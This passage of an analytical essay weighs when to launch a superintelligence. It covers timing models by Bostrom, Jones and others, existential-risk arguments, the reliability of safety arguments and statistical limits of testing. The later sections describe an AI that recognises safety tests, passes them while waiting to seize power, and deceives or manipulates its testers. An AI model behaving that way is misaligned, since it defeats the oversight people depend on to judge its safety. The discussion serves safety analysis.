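Binder's rule leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, focuses on them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, society can use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life for a typical American at about six times what that person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer. Society should stop using the AI once the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the risk.

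Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten if the yearly risk is 1%, or five if it is 2%. The value of a year of life already puts the ratio above five, so at 2% risk society should stop immediately.

If using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long society should use it depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life, society should stop much sooner. In one standard version of this assumption, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason than the rich to take the gamble.

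Jones's other model is closer to a launch, because the whole risk comes at once. It gives the highest risk at which adopting the AI is better than never adopting it:

| What a successful AI brings | Each doubling of wealth adds about the same to welfare | Wealth can improve life only up to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth a year, and death rates fall by half | 57% | 29% |

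If there is a limit to what wealth can do for people, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of catastrophe. Longer lives justify much more risk, because living longer directly offsets some chance of dying in a catastrophe. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He recognises that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and they would accept less risk.

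One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives more weight to the future in the version of his model with infinite consumption and halved death rates, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every future generation would also live longer. If AI doubled human lifespans, the population would eventually double, so someone who wanted to maximize the total years of happy life would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

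But Jones compares adoption now with no adoption ever. If people can adopt a safer AI thirty years later, nearly all future generations still get the longer lives. A 91% limit therefore doesn't justify launching at a risk of 91%, or even 20%, while the risk is still falling. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before doing this kind of calculation. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden's extension of his work, lets society pause to make AI safer. After an error in the code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that a pause is optimal in some cases.

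### Is so much caution fanatical?

Arguments from astronomical stakes can seem to justify too much, because if the future might contain trillions of trillions of people, even a one in a billion chance of saving it could outweigh any certain good we might do today. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists opposition to fanaticism among the main ways to resist the case for reducing existential risk. Others include risk aversion, the view that there is no duty to create happy people, and the view that duties to people now, such as making up for past injustice, come first.

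The timing rule itself is less open to this charge than it looks. A failed launch and a background disaster lose the same future, so the size of that future cancels out, and someone who valued it a thousand times less would choose the same date. Even someone who ignores tiny probabilities can think it worthwhile to cut a risk from 20% to 1%.

The objection is more serious for the last part of a very long wait. With a hazard of one in a million, the risk at launch is already down to 0.1% after 50 years, but the rule requires another 44 years of waiting. For a population of eight billion, removing a 0.1% risk saves eight million lives on average. Billions of people would die during those 44 years, and a superintelligence that saved just one in a hundred of them would save more lives than the extra wait. The extra wait therefore makes sense only if people who don't yet exist count for a great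 deal.

A 0.1% chance of killing everyone is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make fanaticism look absurd. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power worry about probabilities much lower than 0.1%. The charge of fanaticism fits better near the end of the wait, when people would spend 22 years reducing the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. If life after a good launch would be enormously better than life before it, a discount rate affects the timing rule like extra background hazard, and even a low rate can remove almost the whole case for a long wait. With a hazard of 0.1%, a discount rate of 1% shortens the best wait from 29 years to about seven, and people launch at a risk of 9.5%. A discount rate of 2.4% shortens it to about five months, the same as a hazard of 2.5% with no discounting.

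Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, goes through the usual reasons for discounting. People can invest money and will probably be richer later, which is a reason to discount money but not happiness. The timing rule already includes the risk that future people never exist in *m*, so discounting for it as well would count it twice. The remaining reason is simply a preference for having good things sooner. People may feel this about their own lives, but Ord cites experimental evidence that they are roughly indifferent about when benefits go to others. He also thinks, as most moral philosophers do, that people matter equally whenever they live.

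This is a good case against discounting other people's welfare just because it comes later, but governments may still do it. A government that discounts at 2.4% a year will see little point in a long wait.

### Will the long future be safe?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count equally and looks for mistakes in the arithmetic. Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on humanity probably lasting a very long time if it survives the present danger. But to last that long, humanity has to survive every later century too. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century.

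*High risk, low reward* shows that if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years of human life at its present value, not ten million. In this model, higher risk makes each percentage point of reduction worth less, because a world that escapes one disaster will probably soon face another. People who think the world is very dangerous often draw the opposite conclusion and take the danger as a reason to care more about existential risk.

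A short period of danger followed by lasting safety would restore much of the value. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries. If someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the value depends on what comes afterwards:

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 160 |

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century in all three cases. Thorstad argues that neither growing wisdom nor growing wealth is likely to make humanity safe soon enough. But he explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI will make humanity safe, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. Advocates of the three-step plan hope for something close to this, so he does not address their main assumption.

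*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will last a billion years or that it won't. It also explains that when the annual risk of extinction is uncertain, the lower estimates account for most of the chance of long-term survival. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and almost all of that comes from the lower figure. Over thirty years, however, averaging the risks gives nearly the same result as averaging the chances of survival.

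If Thorstad's doubts are justified, they are a reason to wait longer. The simple rule assumes that a good launch removes the background hazard for good. Suppose instead that it only lowers the yearly hazard from *m* to *n*, and that a year of human life is worth the same before and after. To get the most years in expectation, people should launch when

*P* = (*m* − *n*) / (*k* + *m*).

If the hazard is 0.1% and a good launch would halve it, the best wait grows from 29 years to about 36, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.5%. If the launch wouldn't lower the hazard, the acceptable risk is zero, and people shouldn't launch for the sake of survival, however long they have worked on alignment. They might still launch to make life better. If a good launch halved the hazard and each year after it were worth ten times as much as a year before it, the best wait would return to about 30 years.

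## How long should the wait be if only people alive today count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. A delay of a few decades matters very little on the impersonal view of *Astronomical Waste*, but many people alive today would die before it ended and never benefit from superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them.

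Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient can wait in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but may die in the meantime. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

### Now or never

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk *P* raises life expectancy if

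(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom told critics of the paper that he wasn't calling a 97% risk acceptable. That figure is only the limit below which average life expectancy goes up, and most people would refuse many gambles that raise the average. The limit also depends heavily on how much a superintelligence could extend people's lives. If they gained only 20 years, it would be 33%. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. If one person in a hundred gained 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise to about 54 years, and the limit would be 25%.

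The biggest omission is the option of waiting. With a 90% risk, an immediate launch gives people 140 years on average, which is better than the 40 they would have without superintelligence. But if twenty years of research would cut the risk to 10%, waiting would give them about 780 years, after allowing for those who die in the meantime.

### When people can wait

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the launch date. Before the launch, they have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. Afterwards, the chance is far smaller. The mathematics is the same as in Binder's rule, except that the hazard is a person's own death instead of the loss of humanity's future.

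If the risk at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. Binder's rule, with a background hazard of 0.1%, gives 29 years from the same starting point. The first wait is much shorter because individual people are in much more danger than humanity is.

Bostrom then adds three refinements:

- **Discounting:** people care 3% less about each later year of life. This makes 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years they already expect as about 18, so they have less to win.
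- **Quality of life:** each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year before it.
- **Risk aversion:** extra years matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics. At that strength, people need about a 60% chance of winning before they will stake their lives on a bet that would double them.

Each row of this table keeps the refinements in the rows above it. The risk falls by 10% a year throughout.

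| Version of the model | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With a better life after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The refinements also change the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never question. It falls from 97% to 44% with discounting, rises to 72% if life also becomes twice as good, and falls to 61% with risk aversion.

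In the last version, people who start with a 20% risk launch when it has fallen to 17.9%, those who start at 50% launch at 20.6%, and those who start at 80% launch at 21.4%. All of them launch when they are about 80% confident of success, while the three-step plan calls for near certainty. They would launch at a lower risk if research went faster. If the risk halved every year, even people who started at 99% would launch within five years, at a risk of about 4%. If it fell by only 1% a year, people who started at 50% would launch after 4.4 years, with the risk still at 48%.

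One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short wait. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of today's eight billion people, or 200 million, die each year. The real figure is about 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year or about 0.8%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait in the first row becomes about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population is getting older. The correction matters less once people discount the future. In the third row, the wait starting from a 50% risk grows from 6.7 years to about 11.

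### Fast to build, slow to launch

Research might reduce the risk faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects the best opportunities just after somebody has built a system that could become a superintelligence but hasn't yet released it. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities to help them. Before that, they can study only weaker systems, and later, progress would slow because they would have solved the easier problems.

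In his first scenario, the system already exists. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 20%, the pause should last 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. After that, the risk falls too slowly to justify the deaths and delay from waiting longer.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Those ten years reduce the risk by 40%, while the first 1.3 years with the real system reduce it by 48%. If people could build the system immediately, they would do better to build it and then pause for 1.3 years than to wait the ten years first, unless the initial risk were very high. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this advice to build the system quickly and then pause.

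Bostrom chose the rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The model also assumes that the system does no harm until people launch it. If it might escape during testing, building it sooner and pausing for a long time afterwards would both be less attractive. A company that hurried and then couldn't pause would launch at a risk of 20% instead of 10%. In early 2026, Bostrom put the leading company's advantage at a few months, which is too short for the pause he recommends.

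A successful halt would make the pause possible, but Bostrom worries that the pause might never end. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading company uses up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and a global ban could become permanent. Under the three-step plan, no competitors would remain to end the wait.

Bostrom compares endless postponement to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. It could happen even if everyone involved were consistent. If the people in charge were always healthy and fairly young, they might prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then similar people would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks this is most likely when a single actor or an international body has wide discretion over the date.

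If the model recommends a three-year wait, running it again a year later would give a two-year wait, because the risk would have fallen in the meantime. In the simplest version, for example, people launch once the risk falls below about 19%, and running the model again doesn't change that date. One commenter thought the model would instead put off the launch forever, because anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same three-year wait.

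Bostrom also warns that pausing too early could leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered more. For this and other reasons, he says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### If people stop dying during the wait

The case for an early launch depends mainly on how many people would die before a later one. An AI that had halted all other projects might be able to reduce that number by sharing new medicines during the wait. In the simplest model, with an initial risk of 20%, cutting the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 1.25% would lengthen the best wait from eight months to 6.6 years.

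Bostrom considers a much larger improvement, in which the death rate falls at the start of the wait to the level he expects after a successful launch. The next table uses his first scenario, in which research slows after the initial burst. It gives the best wait, followed by the risk at launch that his assumptions imply.

| Initial risk | Deaths continue, 3% discount rate | Deaths fall sharply, 3% discount rate | Deaths fall sharply, 1.5% discount rate |
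|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years, 10% | 1.3 years, 10% | 5.1 years, 9% |
| 50% | 1.3 years, 26% | 6.3 years, 20% | 14.9 years, 17% |
| 80% | 6.3 years, 32% | 18.0 years, 26% | 33.8 years, 19% |

Someone who starts at 80% would wait 18 years instead of about six, or almost 34 with the lower discount rate. Even after the longest wait, launching has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. People in the model still launch because they discount the future and expect life to become twice as good.

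Without discounting or risk aversion, Bostrom's assumptions imply that people who start at a risk of 80% should wait about 150 years and launch when the risk is just under 2%. If life after the launch were no better than life during the wait, they would have no reason to accept any risk by launching. Waiting for near certainty can therefore make sense even if future generations count for nothing, but only if people can live long and well in the meantime and care about their distant future almost as much as about next year.

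Whether they should care that much is less obvious here than on the impersonal view, because Ord's case against discounting concerns other people's welfare. Someone who prefers a good year now to one in the 24th century is discounting only their own life, and nobody else has an obvious right to correct them.

Bostrom agrees with the general point about safety, and told a commenter that if people became "both individually and collectively safe", the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development. Medicine alone would not be enough, since a war could still kill people who had stopped dying of disease. People could also accept a longer wait before any cure arrived if they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, because it would carry no more risk of death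 than a wait of less than ten years does now.

He doubts that deaths would fall quickly before a launch, because new treatments need trials and take a long time to reach everyone. One commenter fairly complained that he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, though he admits it could change his conclusions. The AI in the three-step plan might speed up both research and distribution. But an AI able to transform medicine would have dangerous abilities in biology, so adding that task would make a limited AI harder to keep safe.

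Freezing people after death, in the hope that later technology could revive them, might require less from the AI. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. If they do, a death during the wait would not have to be final. But he considers the social obstacles formidable, since very few people have signed up in the decades the methods have existed.

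The halt could also make the wait more dangerous. Bostrom models a doubling of the death rate, which a war or new biological weapons might cause. With an initial risk of 80%, this shortens the best wait from 6.3 years to 2.6.

### The old and the young

People who agree on all the facts may still want different dates. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the simplest model, someone with ten years left to live should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years.

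The difference is even larger for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, because Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone that person's present death rate. An immediate launch would therefore not lower the 20-year-old's chance of dying in the next year. If they care only about how long they live, they should wait until age begins to raise that chance, as long as research is still reducing the risk at launch.

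Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off is a reason to launch sooner. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Some people think a life is largely complete at about 70 and that extra years add little. On that view, old people gain little from a launch and young people could lose the normal lifespan they expect, so the wait should be much longer. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive mostly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a superintelligence might remove. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

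The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it also weakens the assumption in Bostrom's main models that life after a launch is twice as good. If someone won't trade more than one month in twelve for excellent health, then a year in excellent health is worth at most about 9% more to them than a year in their current health. Better health alone apparently wouldn't make life twice as good, though wealth and new experiences might make up the difference.

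### What people want besides longer lives

In the discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. People alive today have these wishes, so a person-affecting view can count them.

Bostrom argues that concern for children and other relatives has roughly offsetting effects on when people want to launch. Old people may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't account for the grandchildren people hope to have or the wish for humanity to continue.

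Even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter recalculated the simplest model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from almost 19% to about 6%.

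Bostrom accepts that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis. He writes in his introduction that he had planned to include the impersonal view but left it for future work, "which might never get done". He told Kulveit that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible ethical view, like one party in a parliament.

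Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, doubted that the person-affecting view deserves even that much influence. He said he felt much the same about it as about the goal of someone who doesn't mind killing other people to avoid dying, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had thought this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. The comparison is unfair to people who want to save billions of strangers from dying. The historical argument is better, because most of us are glad that our ancestors didn't take such a gamble. But Bostrom assumes that people today have a realistic chance of living for centuries, which our ancestors didn't have.

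The two also disagreed about what governments care about. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Another commenter cited a survey in which people who were asked directly about human extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. That is some evidence against Habryka, but the respondents may still think extinction is very bad.

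*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* gives another reason to put people alive today first, which is that we can reliably predict only the short-term effects of a policy. This is a good reason to doubt estimates of how many people might live in a billion years, but a much weaker reason to launch early, because a launch that killed everyone would cause eight billion deaths in the short term.

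Another reader objected that the models treat death as the worst possible result. A superintelligence could also leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. If servitude would be as bad as a successful launch is good, it would count about twice as heavily as death, and people would have a stronger reason to wait for research that made servitude less likely.

### Who may take the gamble?

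Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, worries in *Full speed ahead!* that politicians and AI companies will treat Bostrom's paper as permission to hurry. He accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a "deniability clause" that lets him answer any objection to the conclusions by saying he was only exploring one point of view. When Kulveit raised a similar concern, Bostrom admitted that people might well misuse the paper.

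Haggstrom is particularly angry that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks that if you offered people a life of 1,000 years in exchange for accepting even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030, the average person would think you were crazy. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent to the launch, but he doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban.

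Bostrom had answered a similar objection by separating the analysis from the decision. A patient presumably makes the final choice about surgery, but it still helps to work out the risks first. He also expects the process that decides when to launch to be less than ideal, so it is useful for everybody to know what is in their interest. This is a good defence of doing the calculations, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's question, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life.

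One commenter tried to illustrate the problem using Bostrom's note that *P* can also stand for the share of humanity that would die in a launch. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse.

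Bostrom replied that the certain deaths would leave people with very unequal lives, even if a fair lottery chose the victims. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. This second reply is strongest when many companies are developing AI and nobody is in charge. It is much weaker for whoever controls the launch after a halt, because they would have stopped technological progress themselves, and launching a superintelligence would be a deliberate act that they knew might kill everyone.

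Refusing to launch also favors some people over others. A dying woman who would gladly accept a 20% risk could say that the people in charge were sacrificing her so that healthier people could wait for better odds. A vote would let her take part in the decision, but the conflict would remain because the losing side would still have to live or die by the other side's choice. Sharing medicine during the wait would do more to reduce the conflict, because it would give her more time to wait.

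## How confident can anyone be that alignment is solved?

Under the three-step plan, people launch only when they are very confident that alignment is solved. "Solved" can mean several things, so it helps to specify which meaning is intended before asking how confident they can be.

### What counts as solved

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, proposes a fairly modest definition. People have solved the alignment problem once they have:

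- built superintelligent AI agents;
- become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely;
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases;
- avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominating the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving alignment from two other ways to prevent disaster. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for a few purposes, such as mathematics. People might still get most of the benefits of superintelligence from uploaded humans, or from large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people. A world that has halted all AI projects is avoiding the problem, and it must keep doing so until it has a better option.

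The definition deliberately doesn't require people to know how to align anything smarter than the first superintelligences, to be able to keep up with reckless competitors, or to be safe for even the next few decades. Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't try to work all this out in advance, because the first safe superintelligences could help. They might design safe successors, or report that they can't. If they can't, people would have lost little, since people would hardly have done better alone.

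A successful halt removes the reckless competitors, but safety at every level of ability becomes more important, because nobody can undo the launch. A superintelligence that people can still supervise and switch off may meet Carlsmith's definition, but one that acts freely and builds its own successors has to stay safe at levels of ability that nobody has studied. So people could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and still have good reason to postpone the launch, though they would have superintelligent help.

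### Problems that remain after alignment

Carlsmith's definition also allows a dictator to own the superintelligence, because the benefits only have to be available to somebody. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (Dickens, 2026) lists dangers that would remain even if AIs did what their owners wanted. People could use AIs to cause enormous harm or stage a coup. Nearly everyone could gradually lose their work and influence. AIs or animals might suffer on a vast scale, and a moral mistake could become permanent. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. If there were eight and people had an independent 95% chance of solving each, they would have only a 66% chance of solving them all.

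Dickens thinks that leaving these problems to the aligned superintelligence creates a dilemma. If the AI's values are fixed, people have to answer the moral questions before the launch. If the AI is corrigible, they can think for as long as they like after it, but the first person to control the AI could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would prevent that but would also let criminals use it. Dickens allows that some design might avoid both dangers, but thinks such a design is a long way off.

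One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI that really wants what its owner would want after full reflection will treat animals, other AIs and unemployed people as well as that owner would wish. In the commenter's view, the only remaining question is whose values the AI gets, which would be an extremely important political struggle but not a puzzle that nobody knows how to think about. Dickens found the steps reasonable but replied that power-hungry people would win the struggle. Another commenter added that a superintelligence could be brilliant at science and still bad at philosophy, so it might misjudge what its owner would want on reflection.

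The first commenter is probably right that alignment would turn many of these problems into political ones, but political problems can ruin a launch too. Suppose researchers are 99.9% sure that a superintelligence will follow its instructions, and 90% sure that its controllers will give it good ones. The launch would then have about a 10% chance of going badly, and perfect alignment would lower this by only about 0.1 percentage points. People in that position should spend the remaining time before launch on sharing power, not on more alignment research.

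### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose researchers eventually calculate that the launch has a one in a million chance of ending in catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why people shouldn't simply adopt that figure. It is the risk if the researchers' argument is sound, and the argument might be wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall risk is

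P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, this gives

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. A more impressive calculation would hardly help. If the researchers had arrived at one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about one in 1,000.

When an argument puts the risk at almost zero, a flaw in it is more likely to have led to an underestimate than an overestimate, because nearly every alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that with ordinary estimates, a flawed argument could just as easily have overestimated the risk.

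Flawed arguments are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46.

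The other unknown in the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong. This may be very small for a particle collider, which could be harmless even if every argument for its safety failed, but it could be very large for a superintelligence, since many people expect an unaligned one to kill everybody. The table shows how reliable a safety argument would have to be. Its first and last rows roughly match the best risks at launch under Binder's timing rule, for yearly background hazards of 0.1% and one in a million respectively.

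| Highest acceptable risk at launch | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw, if a flaw means a 10% risk | If it means a 50% risk | If it means a 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 90,000 |

Careful researchers might meet the standard in the first row with one very well-tested argument. The standard in the last row looks out of reach for any single argument, given how often scientists make mistakes. People who waited 94 years to reduce the risk to one in 100,000 might succeed, but they would find it very hard to know that they had.

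### What more arguments and more time can add

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is 10%, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 100,000.

Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. Some people feared that the collider would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. The study argues that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which present physics suggests they couldn't do. If they did lose it, collisions in nature should be making similar black holes all the time, and any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that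 astronomers can still see.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the third argument, which relies on billions of years of natural particle collisions, because there are no past launches of superintelligences whose results anyone can observe.

Additional arguments also help much less if they share an assumption. Suppose half of each argument's 1% chance of being wrong comes from the assumption that researchers can read an AI's goals from the activity inside its network. However many such arguments researchers collect, there is still at least a 0.5% chance that they are all wrong. Lord Kelvin made this sort of mistake when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactivity also produces heat, so a colleague who checked his work with the same physics would have got the same wrong answer.

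Time helps because it gives critics a chance to find such mistakes. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people would see the same evidence even if their planet had survived only through extraordinary luck. The corrected estimate of the risk was reassuringly low, at less than one in a trillion per year. Finding a similar flaw five years after launching a superintelligence could be too late.

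Suppose a new safety argument has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and critics would have a 50% chance of finding that flaw in each five-year period. If nobody has found one after 30 years, the chance that it exists has dropped to about 0.17%. This is a good reason to wait a long time even if researchers have stopped making the AI safer. But critics may not find flaws at such a steady rate, since a small field in which everyone has learned the same theory could overlook a mistake for a century.

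### Three in a million

People have previously had to decide how much risk to everyone is acceptable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question more closely. In a report dated 1946, the year after the July 1945 test, they judged ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

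The only documented attempt to set a limit comes from Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the writer Pearl Buck recalled in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later denied that there was ever such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck recalled.

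With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 deaths on average. Compton also seems to have compared his limit with the calculated risk, without adding the chance that the calculation was wrong. American bomb designers got an important calculation wrong nine years later, when they overlooked the part lithium-7 would play in the Castle Bravo test. They expected the bomb to release between four and eight megatons of energy, but it released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. If the ignition calculation had a one in 1,000 chance of a similar oversight, and the oversight meant a 1% chance of ignition, the added risk was one in 100,000, about three times the limit Buck remembered.

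Other scientists have chosen very different limits. Physicists at CERN described a risk of about two in 100 million over ten years as safe for the New York collider. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this amounted to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, has said he might accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI in return for its benefits. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

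Kent also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit on risk well before anyone planned to run it. A halt would give people time to do this. Otherwise, a team that had worked for 30 years and reduced the risk to 1.2% might decide that 1.2% was acceptable because that was the level it had reached.

### Thirty thousand tests

Testing an AI may look more reliable than arguing about it. If an AI passes *n* independent tests that represent what it will face later, statisticians can put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. The limit comes from solving

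(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If the true failure rate were higher than *p*, the AI would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

A single failure would raise the number of tests needed in the third row from 30,000 to about 47,000. An automated system could run that many, but making them independent and representative is much harder. If 30,000 tests are variations on a few situations, they may reveal little more than a few tests would. And no test reproduces the launch itself, because a test in which the AI could really take over the world would already be a launch.

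This matters most if the AI wants power and is waiting for a real opportunity. Suppose it recognises tests so well that it mistakes only one in a million for a real opportunity. It would then have a 97% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. If people initially thought there was a 10% chance that their AI was like this, its perfect record should lower their estimate only to 9.7%.

Häggström concludes that present safety tests are circular, because people can trust the results only if the AI isn't deceiving them, which is one of the things they need to find out. He adds that testers have to run an AI before they know whether it is dangerous, so a very persuasive one could manipulate them during the test. Tests can still catch an AI that is bad at deception, or a well-meaning one that has misunderstood its instructions, but they are least useful against a skilled deceiver, the kind of AI people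 fear most.

### Twenty passes in a row

In one version of Bostrom's timing model, a system undergoes safety tests and fails each one with probability *r*, the same as its risk of causing a catastrophe when launched. This is a generous assumption about how well tests reveal that risk.

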